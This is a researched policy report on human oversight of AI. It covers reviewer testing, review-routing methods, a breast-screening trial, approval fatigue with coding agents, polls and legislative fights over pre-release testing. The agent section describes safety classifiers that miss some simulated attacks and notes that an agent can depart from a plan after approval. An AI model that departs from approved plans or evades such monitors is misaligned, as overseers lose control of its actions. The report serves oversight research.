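The developer can build safeguards into the product, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. Under another article, the deployer must assign the overseers and ensure they have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer therefore largely controls how many cases each overseer reviews and what happens to those who often disagree with the system.

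Article 14 sets no minimum time per case and no share of errors that reviewers must catch. Its most specific rule covers remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

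It is also unclear how an authority would test compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments. A checklist can confirm that a system has a stop button, but finding out whether people press it when they should requires an experiment.

### Which conditions have evidence behind them?

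Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into noticing a problem and acting on it. To notice a problem, people need to get relevant information in time, spot the warning signs and interpret them correctly. To act, they need authority, skill, willingness and a practical way to intervene. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, puts more weight on working conditions. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) calls for reviewers to have enough time and proper training, and to be able to override the system without fear of consequences.

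The evidence for these conditions varies:

- *Authority*: the support comes from cases. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which got different levels of help. Advisers could officially override it, but EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited this.
- *Time*: EDPS cites a paper on aviation, which argues that time pressure worsens automation bias. More time should help, but the paper doesn't tell a benefits office how many minutes a case needs.
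- *Skill*: this has experimental support. Experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than inexperienced ones, though still poorly. EDPS also cites research in which people who met the system's failures during training showed less automation bias. General teaching about AI may not be enough, since wrong advice still misled the physicians in Pakistan who had received 20 hours of it.
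- *Information*: experiments disagree about explanations. In a 2021 study of 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, wrong recommendations with simple explanations made their choices less accurate. A 2023 study cited by EDPS suggests that well-designed explanations can reduce overreliance.
- *No penalty for overriding*: the support comes from interviews and cases. Professionals in the European Commission's experiment said afterwards that they were unwilling to challenge their employer's guidelines.

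*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that reviewers form their own view before seeing the AI's, and the research on deference supports this. The paper also recommends that reviewers give written reasons whether they agree with the system or override it. If only overrides need a written reason, agreeing is always less work.

### Testing the reviewers

An organisation can measure *d* and *f* before it relies on human review by giving reviewers cases with known answers, including some with planted errors, under the time limits they will have at work. It counts the errors they correct and the right answers they reverse, then compares the error rate after review with the system's own. If review makes no difference, the organisation should change the arrangement or stop describing it as protection against errors.

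The planted errors should resemble the system's real mistakes and be about as rare, because people who find an error in every fifth case will probably stay more alert than people who find one in every twentieth. At a 5% error rate, a test needs 2,000 cases to include 100 errors. If reviewers catch 60 of them, the 95% confidence interval for *d*, the share of errors they catch, is about 50% to 69%.

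The test must measure *f* even more precisely than *d*. When the system is wrong in 5% of cases, a rise of one percentage point in *f* does as much damage as a fall of 19 points in *d*. If a trial counts only the errors reviewers catch, reviewers who make the results worse could pass it.

Agreement rates can't replace such a test. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases, according to EDPS. Officers who judged every case correctly would have the same agreement rate if the system were right 95% of the time, but so might officers who hardly read the files.

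Testing can continue after release. In X-ray security screening, software inserts images of fictional threats at unpredictable moments and immediately shows the screener whether they caught each one. A benefits office could plant false cases in the same way, as long as it removes them before anyone acts on them.

While the AI Act was still a proposal, an article in The Parliament Magazine argued that such tests should be compulsory and that the Act's conformity assessment should include randomised trials of human oversight. If people could not prevent a system's biases, the article argued, nobody should use it in that form. It also reported an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

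Article 14 contains no such requirement. The proposal would have provided the evidence that a checklist can't, but a developer's trial wouldn't show how well review works at a deployer that gives its staff half as much time. A better rule might require the developer to run a full trial and each large deployer to repeat a short version with its own reviewers.

### Choosing which cases people read

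Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, propose a way to test an AI system together with its rule for human review. Their method, READY, has three steps:

1. Run the system on cases with known answers and record how confident it says it is in each answer.
2. Use some of the cases to find the cheapest review rule that meets a reliability target, such as sending every answer below 80% confidence to a person.
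3. Freeze the rule and test it on the remaining cases. It passes only if the lower end of the confidence interval reaches the target.

If the system handles a share *c* of cases alone and gets a share *a* of those right, and a share *h* of the remaining cases end up right after human review, the overall reliability is *ca* + (1 − *c*)*h*.

The researchers tested READY on 16 AI systems that answered 750 questions about patient records, such as whether a patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To meet a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. A buyer who compared only accuracy would have missed that GPT-5.4 needed about a third more review.

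Chatrath and colleagues assumed, but did not measure, that people would get 90% of the reviewed cases right. If the true figure were 70%, reliability would fall by 7.8 percentage points with GPT-5.4 and 5.9 with Sonnet 5. READY also reports the lowest reviewer success rate at which a system would still qualify, and a hospital could test whether its own staff meet that rate by planting errors in the cases they review.

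The Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening tested a similar division of work with real readers and patients. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden. The trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to this double reading or to a procedure in which an AI system first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. Two radiologists then read the mammograms that scored 10, and one read the rest. The AI also marked suspicious areas on higher-scoring mammograms.

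| | Two readers, no AI | AI decides the number of readers |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| False positives | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |

The radiologists did 44% fewer readings. The last row of the table is important because a cancer diagnosed between screenings may be one the readers missed. The difference in that row could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to show that the new procedure was not meaningfully worse, and it did.

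MASAI is much better evidence than a test of the AI alone, because it measured the results of radiologists working with the AI. It can't separate the effect of the AI's scores from that of its marks, and it doesn't show how often radiologists corrected the AI. It also tested only one product in one country and did not measure deaths. Some of the extra cancers detected might never have caused harm.

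### Agents that act faster than people can read

An *AI agent* carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files, running commands and sending messages. Developers often make it ask permission along the way. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 agent systems in use, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this kind of oversight wears out the overseer. Users must pursue their own goals while judging a stream of technical actions, and after many requests they stop paying attention, a problem called *approval fatigue*. Over time, people who delegate their work may also lose the skill they need to check it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend deliberate pauses at important points, rotating overseers, and practice to maintain skills. These remedies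 are plausible but need testing on agents. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research on oversight is conceptual or based on artificial tasks.

Anthropic has published the best figures on approval fatigue. Its programming agent, Claude Code, traditionally asked users for approval before acting, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. In an experiment, 1,053 paid testers worked with the agent and were each shown one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

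Anthropic also tested *auto mode*, in which a classifier checks each action and blocks risky ones. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that it missed, so requiring both checks would have raised the total to 943.

The experiment favours automated checking, but Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than a real programmer. Anthropic also doesn't report how often auto mode blocked harmless commands in the experiment, so the comparison covers *d* but not *f*. In a separate test, the classifier still missed 7% of artificial attacks from Apollo Research, an AI safety company, after improvements.

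Many experienced Claude Code users have moved from approving each action to monitoring the agent as it works. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic sees these interruptions as a sign of active monitoring. But the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing information or corrections, and another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The figures don't measure how many dangerous actions users stopped.

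People seem to pay more attention when they have fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its requests to take single actions. Some of those rejections may only mean the user wanted something different. An agent can also depart from a plan after a person approves it.

An agent could also ask for approval only before actions that nobody can undo. In Anthropic's data from early 2026, 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, which would mean about eight requests per 1,000 actions. Claude classified the actions itself, and most of the work was low-risk, so the share could be much higher for an agent that makes payments or manages a company's servers. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

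## Does public understanding change support for these checks?

Polls using several different questions have found that most Americans want AI systems tested before release. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) comes from an advocacy group and Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) from a survey company. Both covered the most advanced systems. A University of Maryland survey, the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), covered AI that makes decisions in areas such as hiring, banking and welfare. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports a Gallup survey on who should do the testing. The table shortens the questions.

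| Survey | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Must companies submit advanced models for government safety review before release, or may they choose? | Required 65%, voluntary 22%, not sure 14% |
| Verasight, June 2026 | 1,690 adults | Do you support a requirement for independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment? | Support 89%, oppose 11% |
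| Program for Public Consultation, July–August 2025 | 1,202 adults | Should decision-making AI have to pass a government test before use? | Favour 79% |
| Vigers and Lall | US adults | Who should test AI systems for safety before release? | Independent experts 72%, government 48%, each company 37% |

The answers depend on the wording. Verasight's respondents apparently had to take a side, since the two figures add up to 100%, whereas the AI Policy Institute let people say they were not sure. Leaving out the unsure raises the institute's figure for required review from 65% to 75%. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, reports that support for oversight in that poll ranged from 59% to 78%. Support was lowest on a question about government testing that included critics' arguments, and highest on one where the only alternative was no regulation.

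One of the institute's other questions was leading. It asked people to agree or disagree that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI and that Congress should address it, and 84% agreed. Anyone who wanted Congress to look into the matter could agree only by also accepting that the risk was serious.

Support differs little by political party. In the Maryland survey, 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats favoured the government test. The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026) describes a poll in which 71% of Republican voters preferred mandatory testing and 17% voluntary testing. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for mandatory audits, commissioned the poll.

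Americans are also uneasy about AI in general. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, October 2026) reported that 64% of adults held that view. The month before, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. These figures don't show which checks people want.

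Four in five UK adults want mandatory testing for harms before release, according to MLex's *AI-specific regulation backed by four in five UK adults, survey shows*. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) found that 72% of 3,513 UK residents would feel more comfortable with AI if there were laws and regulation, up from 62% two years earlier. The widest survey, the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), covered 48,340 people in 47 countries. It found that 70% of respondents, and a majority in almost every country, thought AI needed regulation, though regulation can mean many things other than testing before release.

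### What people know about AI

About half of the people in the 47-country survey said they did not understand AI, or when and how organisations use it. Although 90% used social media, half did not know that it relies on AI. Two in five had training or education in AI, but three in five said they could use it effectively.

Surveys give clearer evidence that people distrust AI than that they understand its errors. In the Gallup survey, 60% of Americans distrusted AI to make fair and unbiased decisions. A person can distrust AI without knowing that a hiring tool that is 85% accurate may be wrong about 40% of the applicants it shortlists, as in the first section's example.

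Probably few people know their rights to an explanation or an appeal, since most respondents in the 47 countries were unaware of any law or policy that applied to AI. Yet people seem to want such rights. NatCen's *How does public feel about artificial intelligence* reports that 65% of UK adults would be more comfortable with AI if they could appeal its decisions to a human, and 61% if they could find out how it made those decisions. Colorado's right to human review will help only applicants who know they can ask for it.

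### Do people who know more want more checks?

An education campaign would lead to more checks only if it raised support for them and that support then changed the law. Surveys that compare well-informed people with poorly informed ones can't show whether either would happen, because the two groups differ in other ways.

Age is one of those differences. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 41% of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those aged 65 and over. Suppose 70% of young people and 85% of old people want AI tested, whatever they know about it. If three-quarters of well-informed people are young and three-quarters of poorly informed people are old, support will be 74% among the well-informed and 81% among the poorly informed. Knowledge would appear to reduce support even though it had no effect. Political orientation could create the same false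 impression, since Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence*, find that it shapes how British people see AI.

The best research on public knowledge of AI measures willingness to use AI, not support for these checks. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, gave people multiple-choice tests on AI and asked how willing they were to use it or to let it do a task instead of a human. People with lower scores were usually more receptive, although most people, including all 36 insurance executives the researchers questioned, expect the opposite.

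In one of the seven studies, 234 American undergraduates took a 25-question test and then rated how much of four writing assignments they would let a chatbot do. Ratings were 0.05 points lower on a five-point scale for each extra correct answer, so students with 21 correct answers gave ratings about a third of a point lower, on average, than those with 14. The strength of the link varied between studies. The published statistics imply that test scores accounted for about 10% of the variation in 1,006 Americans' choices between AI and humans for various tasks, but only 0.5% of the variation in how ready another 1,000 people said they were to adopt AI.

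Tully and colleagues attribute the pattern to a sense of magic. People who don't know how a chatbot can write a love poem are more likely to be awed by it, and awe makes them want to use it. In a further experiment that supports this, people who knew more about AI were less keen on it for tasks that seemed to need human qualities, such as writing an opinion piece, but keener on it for tasks that didn't, such as checking facts for a news outlet. The pattern for chatbots may therefore not hold for a tool that sorts job applications.

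The comparison between countries is weaker evidence. It measured AI literacy by factors such as AI-related job titles, programming activity and coursework, which reflect a country's specialists more than its general public. Adjusting for each country's level of development reduced the link by about 40%.

A survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG found the opposite, that people with higher AI literacy trusted and used AI more. The difference may be partly due to how the studies measured literacy. The survey relied heavily on people's own accounts of their understanding and skill, and people who use AI a lot may feel that they understand it.

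Neither project measured whether people who know more about AI want more testing. Someone can be keen on AI and still want it tested. Tully and colleagues also found that people who knew more had less fear of AI's effect on humanity. Education might therefore reduce both the awe that makes people uncritical and the fear that makes some of them want checks. These results don't show which effect would be larger.

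### Does teaching people change their support?

The Maryland survey comes closest to answering this question because respondents read a briefing, and then the best arguments for and against each proposal, before giving their opinion. Experts from both sides had reviewed the arguments. Between 59% and 69% of respondents found each argument against testing convincing, such as the claim that so much caution would hurt innovation, but 79% still favoured testing. At least 48% must therefore have found the most popular counterargument convincing and backed testing anyway.

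This is good evidence that most people support these checks even after hearing the arguments against them. It doesn't show that the briefing changed anyone's mind, because the published results don't include a measure of support before the briefing. Support was also nearly the same in 2024, at 81%.

A *deliberative poll* can measure how opinions change, because it asks a random sample the same questions before and after they study and discuss an issue. A control group is still useful, since opinions may also shift with the news. Members of a *citizens' assembly* also study and discuss an issue, then agree on recommendations. The University of Edinburgh describes a report that calls for a permanent assembly on AI in the UK.

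A randomised experiment on AI education would not be very hard to run. With about 1,900 people, half of them assigned to a short course, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in support from 79% to 84%. Support is already so high that a much larger rise is barely possible. Researchers might learn more by testing whether the course helps people tell a strong check from a weak one.

The University of Melbourne and KPMG compared the same 17 countries in late 2022 and about two years later. Use of AI at work had risen sharply and people had become more worried. Attitudes to regulation were stable, so growing worry did not bring more support for regulation in these countries, although in the UK people's comfort with AI did come to depend more on laws. The comparison can't show how better understanding would affect support for regulation, because people's understanding had not noticeably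 improved.

### Education in practice

The best-known public course is Finland's *Elements of AI*, a free online introduction that the University of Helsinki and the technology company Reaktor launched in 2018, initially aiming to teach 1% of Finns the basics. Enrolment figures don't show whether students changed their minds about testing. Comparing students with non-students afterwards would not settle the question either, because people who sign up are probably more interested in AI to begin with.

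Schools and universities reach people who would never choose a course on AI. However, only half of the students in the 47-country survey, who were mostly in higher education, said their institution had policies on responsible AI use or offered training and support. People in the survey with higher AI literacy used AI more critically, but that too is a correlation.

The EU requires some AI education by law. Article 4 of the AI Act originally obliged developers and deployers to ensure that their staff were AI-literate. A November 2025 proposal would have replaced this duty, according to Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms*. Legislators settled on a weaker duty in the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which also delayed the rules for high-risk systems. Companies must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy"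 among staff and others who operate AI for them, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The stated reason for the change is that the stricter duty burdened companies, especially smaller ones.

In *EU AI Act* (2026), AI Campus welcomes the change as pragmatic and stresses that the duty remains mandatory. It is a learning platform, so it has an interest in companies continuing to train people. The new wording is easier for a small business to follow, but Article 4 doesn't require anyone to measure the results, so a company could comply by offering a course that teaches its staff nothing.

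The duty also covers the wrong people for building public support. It may help a recruiter who uses a ranking tool, though training reviewers has had mixed results. But it does not require anyone to teach job applicants, who might need to ask for an explanation.

### Should people have to understand AI first?

Critics of AI education object that it can shift responsibility from companies to users. No course would show a rejected applicant how a hiring tool treats men and women overall, but the employer could check that in an afternoon. The University of Melbourne and KPMG's model partly supports this objection. In that model, the strongest of four influences on trust was institutional, meaning adequate laws and safeguards and confidence in the organisations that use AI. Knowledge was a separate, weaker influence.

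Companies that sell AI may also shape what people learn about it. Tully and colleagues suggest that companies selling to people who know little about AI could promote its "aura of magic", though they warn against exploiting such customers. A company that follows this advice has a commercial reason not to explain its product fully. The American Marketing Association's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025) raises the question of what companies should tell consumers about AI's limits.

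Other sponsors want people to trust AI for public-spirited reasons. The Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI* describes improving public attitudes as urgent because low trust slows the spread of useful systems, though it also calls for systems that deserve trust. An education programme meant to raise trust might count a drop in demand for checks as a success. Advocacy groups have the opposite incentive, as the leading question about losing control of AI shows. A public course should at least disclose who paid for it and teach how AI systems fail as well as what they can do.

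People can reasonably demand checks on AI without understanding it. Few patients can interpret the results of a clinical trial, but they are entitled to want one before a drug goes on sale. The AI Policy Institute used this comparison in one of its questions, and 68% of voters preferred a formal safety review to leaving most testing to companies. During the dispute over Fable 5 in June 2026, 80% of Verasight's respondents wanted the government to be able to block a risky AI system. But 56% said they didn't know enough about the situation to have an opinion on whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to decide if a model was safe.

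The comparison with medicines is limited because drug regulators have established methods and AI assessors often don't. People who want "independent testing" might be satisfied with a New York bias audit that used randomly generated scores. Public understanding therefore seems less important for deciding whether to have checks than for noticing when a check is worthless, and journalists, researchers and advocacy groups can do much of that for the public.

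### Does public support change the law?

So far, broad public support has often not led to a law. In the Maryland survey, about four in five Americans favoured a government test for decision-making AI in both 2024 and 2025, but Congress has not required one, and the White House's July 2025 plan opposed regulating AI. Colorado dropped its impact assessments in May 2026. The Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* reports that the poll showing 68% support for formal review came out weeks after an executive order that asked developers to take part voluntarily.

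Britain has a similar gap. Parker (2025), in *Great (public) expectations*, points out that the Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models before it won the 2024 election, and has since preferred a lighter approach. Parker works for the Ada Lovelace Institute, which wants AI to be "safe before sale".

Public opinion may still have influence despite these cases, because laws take years to pass and several bills are now before Congress. The existing checks might also have been weaker without public support. To show an effect, researchers would have to compare places or periods where support differed and other pressures, such as lobbying, were similar.

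Polls are also better at measuring what people favour than which issues will affect their vote. *UK Compass*, a study based on focus groups and a survey of 2,774 British adults, argues that views on AI increasingly affect how people vote. In the United States, voters who want more checks may not know which party to support. Ortutay and Sanders report that few Americans think either major party is better at handling AI.

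## Why do legislators adopt, weaken or reject these checks?

In 2024 Colorado's legislators required companies to assess high-risk AI systems for discrimination. They dropped the requirement two years later, before it took effect, and almost none of them voted against doing so.

### Colorado's two-year retreat

Governor Jared Polis signed the 2024 law with reservations. The Colorado Sun (2026) reports that he almost immediately signed a letter promising to change it. The law's main sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, and Attorney General Phil Weiser, whose office would have to enforce it, also signed the letter. They cited the technology industry's concerns. In 2025 the legislature twice failed to agree on changes and only postponed the law's start from February to June 2026.

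Polis then set up a working group of technology companies, other businesses, labour groups and lawyers, which negotiated in private and published a proposal on March 17, 2026. Legislators introduced the resulting bill on May 1 and passed it 11 days later, by 57–6 in the House and 34–1 in the Senate. The Miami Herald counted eight opponents across all the votes, all Republicans. Members of the working group had repeatedly asked legislators not to change the text, because any change could break the truce among the lobbyists.

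Businesses had argued that the 2024 duties were unworkable and would push companies into other states. The Republican senator Lisa Frizell said the law had already driven some away, according to CBS News' *Colorado lawmakers pass new AI Act after years-long battle*. Supporting that claim would require counting the companies that left or stayed away because of the law. The cost of complying was also unknown, since nobody had been required to comply yet. Legislators could have asked a few employers of different sizes to complete a trial assessment and record the hours it took.

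Representative Jennifer Bacon, who co-sponsored the new bill, told a committee that developers should explain their systems more to the deployers, who have to use them correctly, than to the attorney general. The Sum & Substance's *AI bill heads to governor with bipartisan backing* describes this as one reason for dropping the developers' detailed reports to the state. It is a reasonable argument against those reports, but not a reason for deployers to stop assessing their own tools.

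Defenders of the 2024 law answered that its tests were the main protection. The Colorado AFL-CIO, a federation of unions, objected to losing the analyses of discrimination and to allowing 60 days to fix violations, a provision that lasts until 2030. Its director, Dennis Dougherty, nevertheless told the committee that the bill might be "the best we can do right now". The Colorado branch of the American Civil Liberties Union supported the bill.

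Representative Javier Mabrey said the bill did nowhere near enough, but voted for it because some regulation was better than none. Rejecting it would have left the stronger 2024 law in place, but supporters of that law could reasonably doubt that it would ever apply, because the legislature had already postponed it once and a court had suspended its enforcement in April. Some of the 91 legislators who voted for the bill may therefore still have thought testing was necessary.

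### Why the EU postponed its rules

The EU delayed its checks on high-risk systems but kept them. When the European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it argued that member states had not done enough to implement the law and that companies needed more time. The technical standards were also late, and without them each developer has to decide for itself what counts as "sufficiently representative" data, for example.

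The best support for the Commission's proposed delay came from a group with little reason to want one. Armangau, in *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027*, quotes Hanane Taidi, who heads an association of companies that check products for compliance. Taidi said many member states had missed the August 2025 deadline to name supervisory authorities, without which outside assessors could not get official recognition. The lack of recognized assessors matters most for products such as medical devices. Developers of hiring tools assess their own work, so for those tools the missing standards are a better reason for delay.

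Critics doubted that these were the only reasons. The consumer organisation BEUC called the proposal deregulation that would benefit large technology companies almost exclusively. A lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google welcomed the delay and asked for bolder changes. Francine Cunningham, of the law firm Bird & Bird, pointed out that the Commission had used a procedure that skips the usual impact assessment and consultation. Without these, it was harder for outsiders to judge whether a shorter delay would have been enough.

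### Congress in 2026

On September 29, 2026, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. He used unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if any senator objects (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection blocks*). Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected.

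The bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable standards, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Frontier developers would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. They would also have had to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if the incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

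Because one objection is enough to block the bill, this outcome doesn't show how many senators opposed it. Republican Senator John Kennedy had failed to advance an AI shutdown bill by the same procedure earlier that month, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

Cruz said Warner's bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and wanted a role for "independent judges". Cruz was also negotiating with the Republican majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar over the separate Senate bill on blocking unsafe models. Under that bill, Stan reports, a company could challenge a block in federal court. Cruz and Warner both accepted some government control over frontier models but disagreed about who should exercise it. The talks on the separate bill also stalled, and Everett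 and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, report that Cruz and Klobuchar expected no committee action before the November election.

State laws were another obstacle. A House draft published in June would have required large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, but also overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against overriding state laws in the home state of one sponsor, Lori Trahan. Cruz and the White House say companies face a patchwork of state rules. Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* disputes that the patchwork is as dire as the administration claims. The case for a single federal law is stronger if state laws conflict, because a company then can't comply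 with all of them by following the strictest one.

Some Republican leaders opposed any new rules. According to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), House Speaker Mike Johnson said companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium would make the country lose its lead over China, and President Trump called the issue a "hoax". Johnson's argument is much stronger against a moratorium than against giving government testers 45 days of access. Anthropic's staff had already used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it, so the testers could have done most of their work in that time. The 45 days would delay a company more if it wanted to release a model as soon as it was ready.

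At least one of the largest developers, OpenAI, supported regulation. On September 9, it asked Congress to pass mandatory national rules before adjourning. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists its requests, which included independent assessment, incident reports and compulsory tests for misalignment before release. OpenAI also backed four California bills, two of which the governor had just signed, and hoped that Congress would later adopt the states' rules nationally. In the same month, *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) described OpenAI as the company most supportive of the Senate talks.

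OpenAI's call is evidence that it could accept such rules, but not that they are the best ones. A company with a large safety staff can meet requirements that a smaller rival can't afford. OpenAI also initially opposed a California safety law that it later tried to strengthen. Senator Brian Schatz, who co-sponsored Warner's bill, argued that companies heading for enormous stock-market listings could not be trusted to regulate themselves.

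### What do legislators think?

The most direct evidence comes from a survey of American state legislators reported in *How New Issues Become Polarized*. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed 7,355 legislators in December 2021 and received answers from 129 offices in 44 states. Among respondents, 65% preferred to start regulating AI immediately, and 45% would support compulsory risk assessments for certain products. The parties agreed more about the dangers of AI than about how to address them.

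| View | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Would support privacy legislation | 70% | 61% |
| Prefer formal government regulation to softer oversight | 67% | 38% |

Only about 2% of legislators responded, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI. Even a random sample of 129 would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points on the 45% figure. The survey also predates ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence of what legislators think in 2026.

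Jacobson and colleagues also studied how states passed five early measures.

| Measure | Main requirement | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Publish documents about tools that assess defendants before trial | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019 | Tell job applicants when AI reviews their interview videos, and get their consent | Both parties in favour |
| Illinois, 2021 | Report applicants' race if AI alone decides who gets an in-person interview | Some Republicans against |
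| Colorado, 2021 | Insurers test their systems and report the results | Party-line |
| Colorado, 2022 | Pause purchases of facial recognition by police and public schools | Some Republicans in favour |

Notice and transparency requirements usually won support from both parties, while measures about racial bias divided them. Idaho's sponsor got the unanimous vote only after giving up a requirement to show that the tools were free of bias. Colorado's 2026 bill also kept notice requirements and dropped the tests for discrimination.

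Colorado's pause on facial recognition is an exception because it was strict and still won some Republican support. Six academics testified for it, whereas none had testified in the insurance debate a year earlier. Academics may have helped, as legislators from both parties said they would listen to them on specific questions about AI. But only two witnesses opposed the pause, while 14 had opposed the insurance bill or asked for major changes to it. Five enacted measures are too few to separate these possible causes, and they leave out every bill that failed.

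### Does information change what legislators do?

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, tested what gets legislators' attention by working with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Each email contained a story about AI, expert information, or only background on the think tank, and presented AI as either an ethical issue or a matter of technological competition. Each office received one of these six versions at random, with an invitation to a webinar (LSE, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, 2024).

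Expert information raised engagement by 28% compared with background alone, and stories raised it by 34%. The ethical and competitive versions worked equally well. These increases are relative, so if five in every 100 offices had responded to the background email, about seven would have responded to a story. The researchers measured engagement by counting clicks, webinar registrations and attendance, so the experiment shows that information can attract legislators' attention, but not that it improves their understanding or changes their votes.

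Max Crowley, Taylor Scott and their colleagues went further in Congress, matching researchers with offices that wanted evidence on child and family policy. In an earlier pilot, ten offices made 79 requests for help, according to *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact*. *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how the team then randomly assigned 96 offices to get this support or not. Offices that got it said they valued research more for understanding issues, and the bills they introduced used more research.

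This is better evidence than clicks, but it may not apply to AI, because fewer wealthy companies have a stake in child policy. Legislators can also cite research to support positions they already hold. The effect of information can depend on party, too. *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data*, a trial of emails to state legislators about child maltreatment, found that legislators' engagement with the material differed by party.

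In *Legislating while Learning*, Zelizer (2018) used field experiments to study how staff briefings, colleagues' cues and group discussion affect the positions legislators take. Researchers could run a similar experiment on AI policy by offering randomly chosen offices a balanced briefing on pre-release testing, then comparing which bills legislators in the two groups sponsor and how they vote.

### Is lack of understanding to blame?

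In Colorado, a legislator who had spent years on AI moved towards weaker checks, which suggests that ignorance was not the main obstacle to stronger ones. Rodriguez worked on AI for three years, sponsored both laws, and came to describe the first as "pretty aggressive", according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). That could be a change of mind or a concession to get something passed, but a lack of interest in how AI works would not easily explain it.

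Compliance cost is a better explanation for Colorado, because companies raised concerns about it from the start and the state's leaders accepted those concerns within days or weeks. Legislators didn't need good evidence of the cost to be influenced by these concerns. Lobbying probably mattered too, since the interest groups negotiated the framework and persuaded legislators not to alter it. But unions and civil-rights groups also lobbied, so the outcome was partly a bargain between organised interests.

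Pressure on legislators may increase. *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* (Axios, 2026) reports that AI political groups that favour lighter regulation are spending record amounts against state candidates who want tougher rules. Democratic state legislators have responded by sharing draft laws and notes on lobbying in a private chat. This spending shows what the groups want, but it doesn't measure how many votes they have changed.

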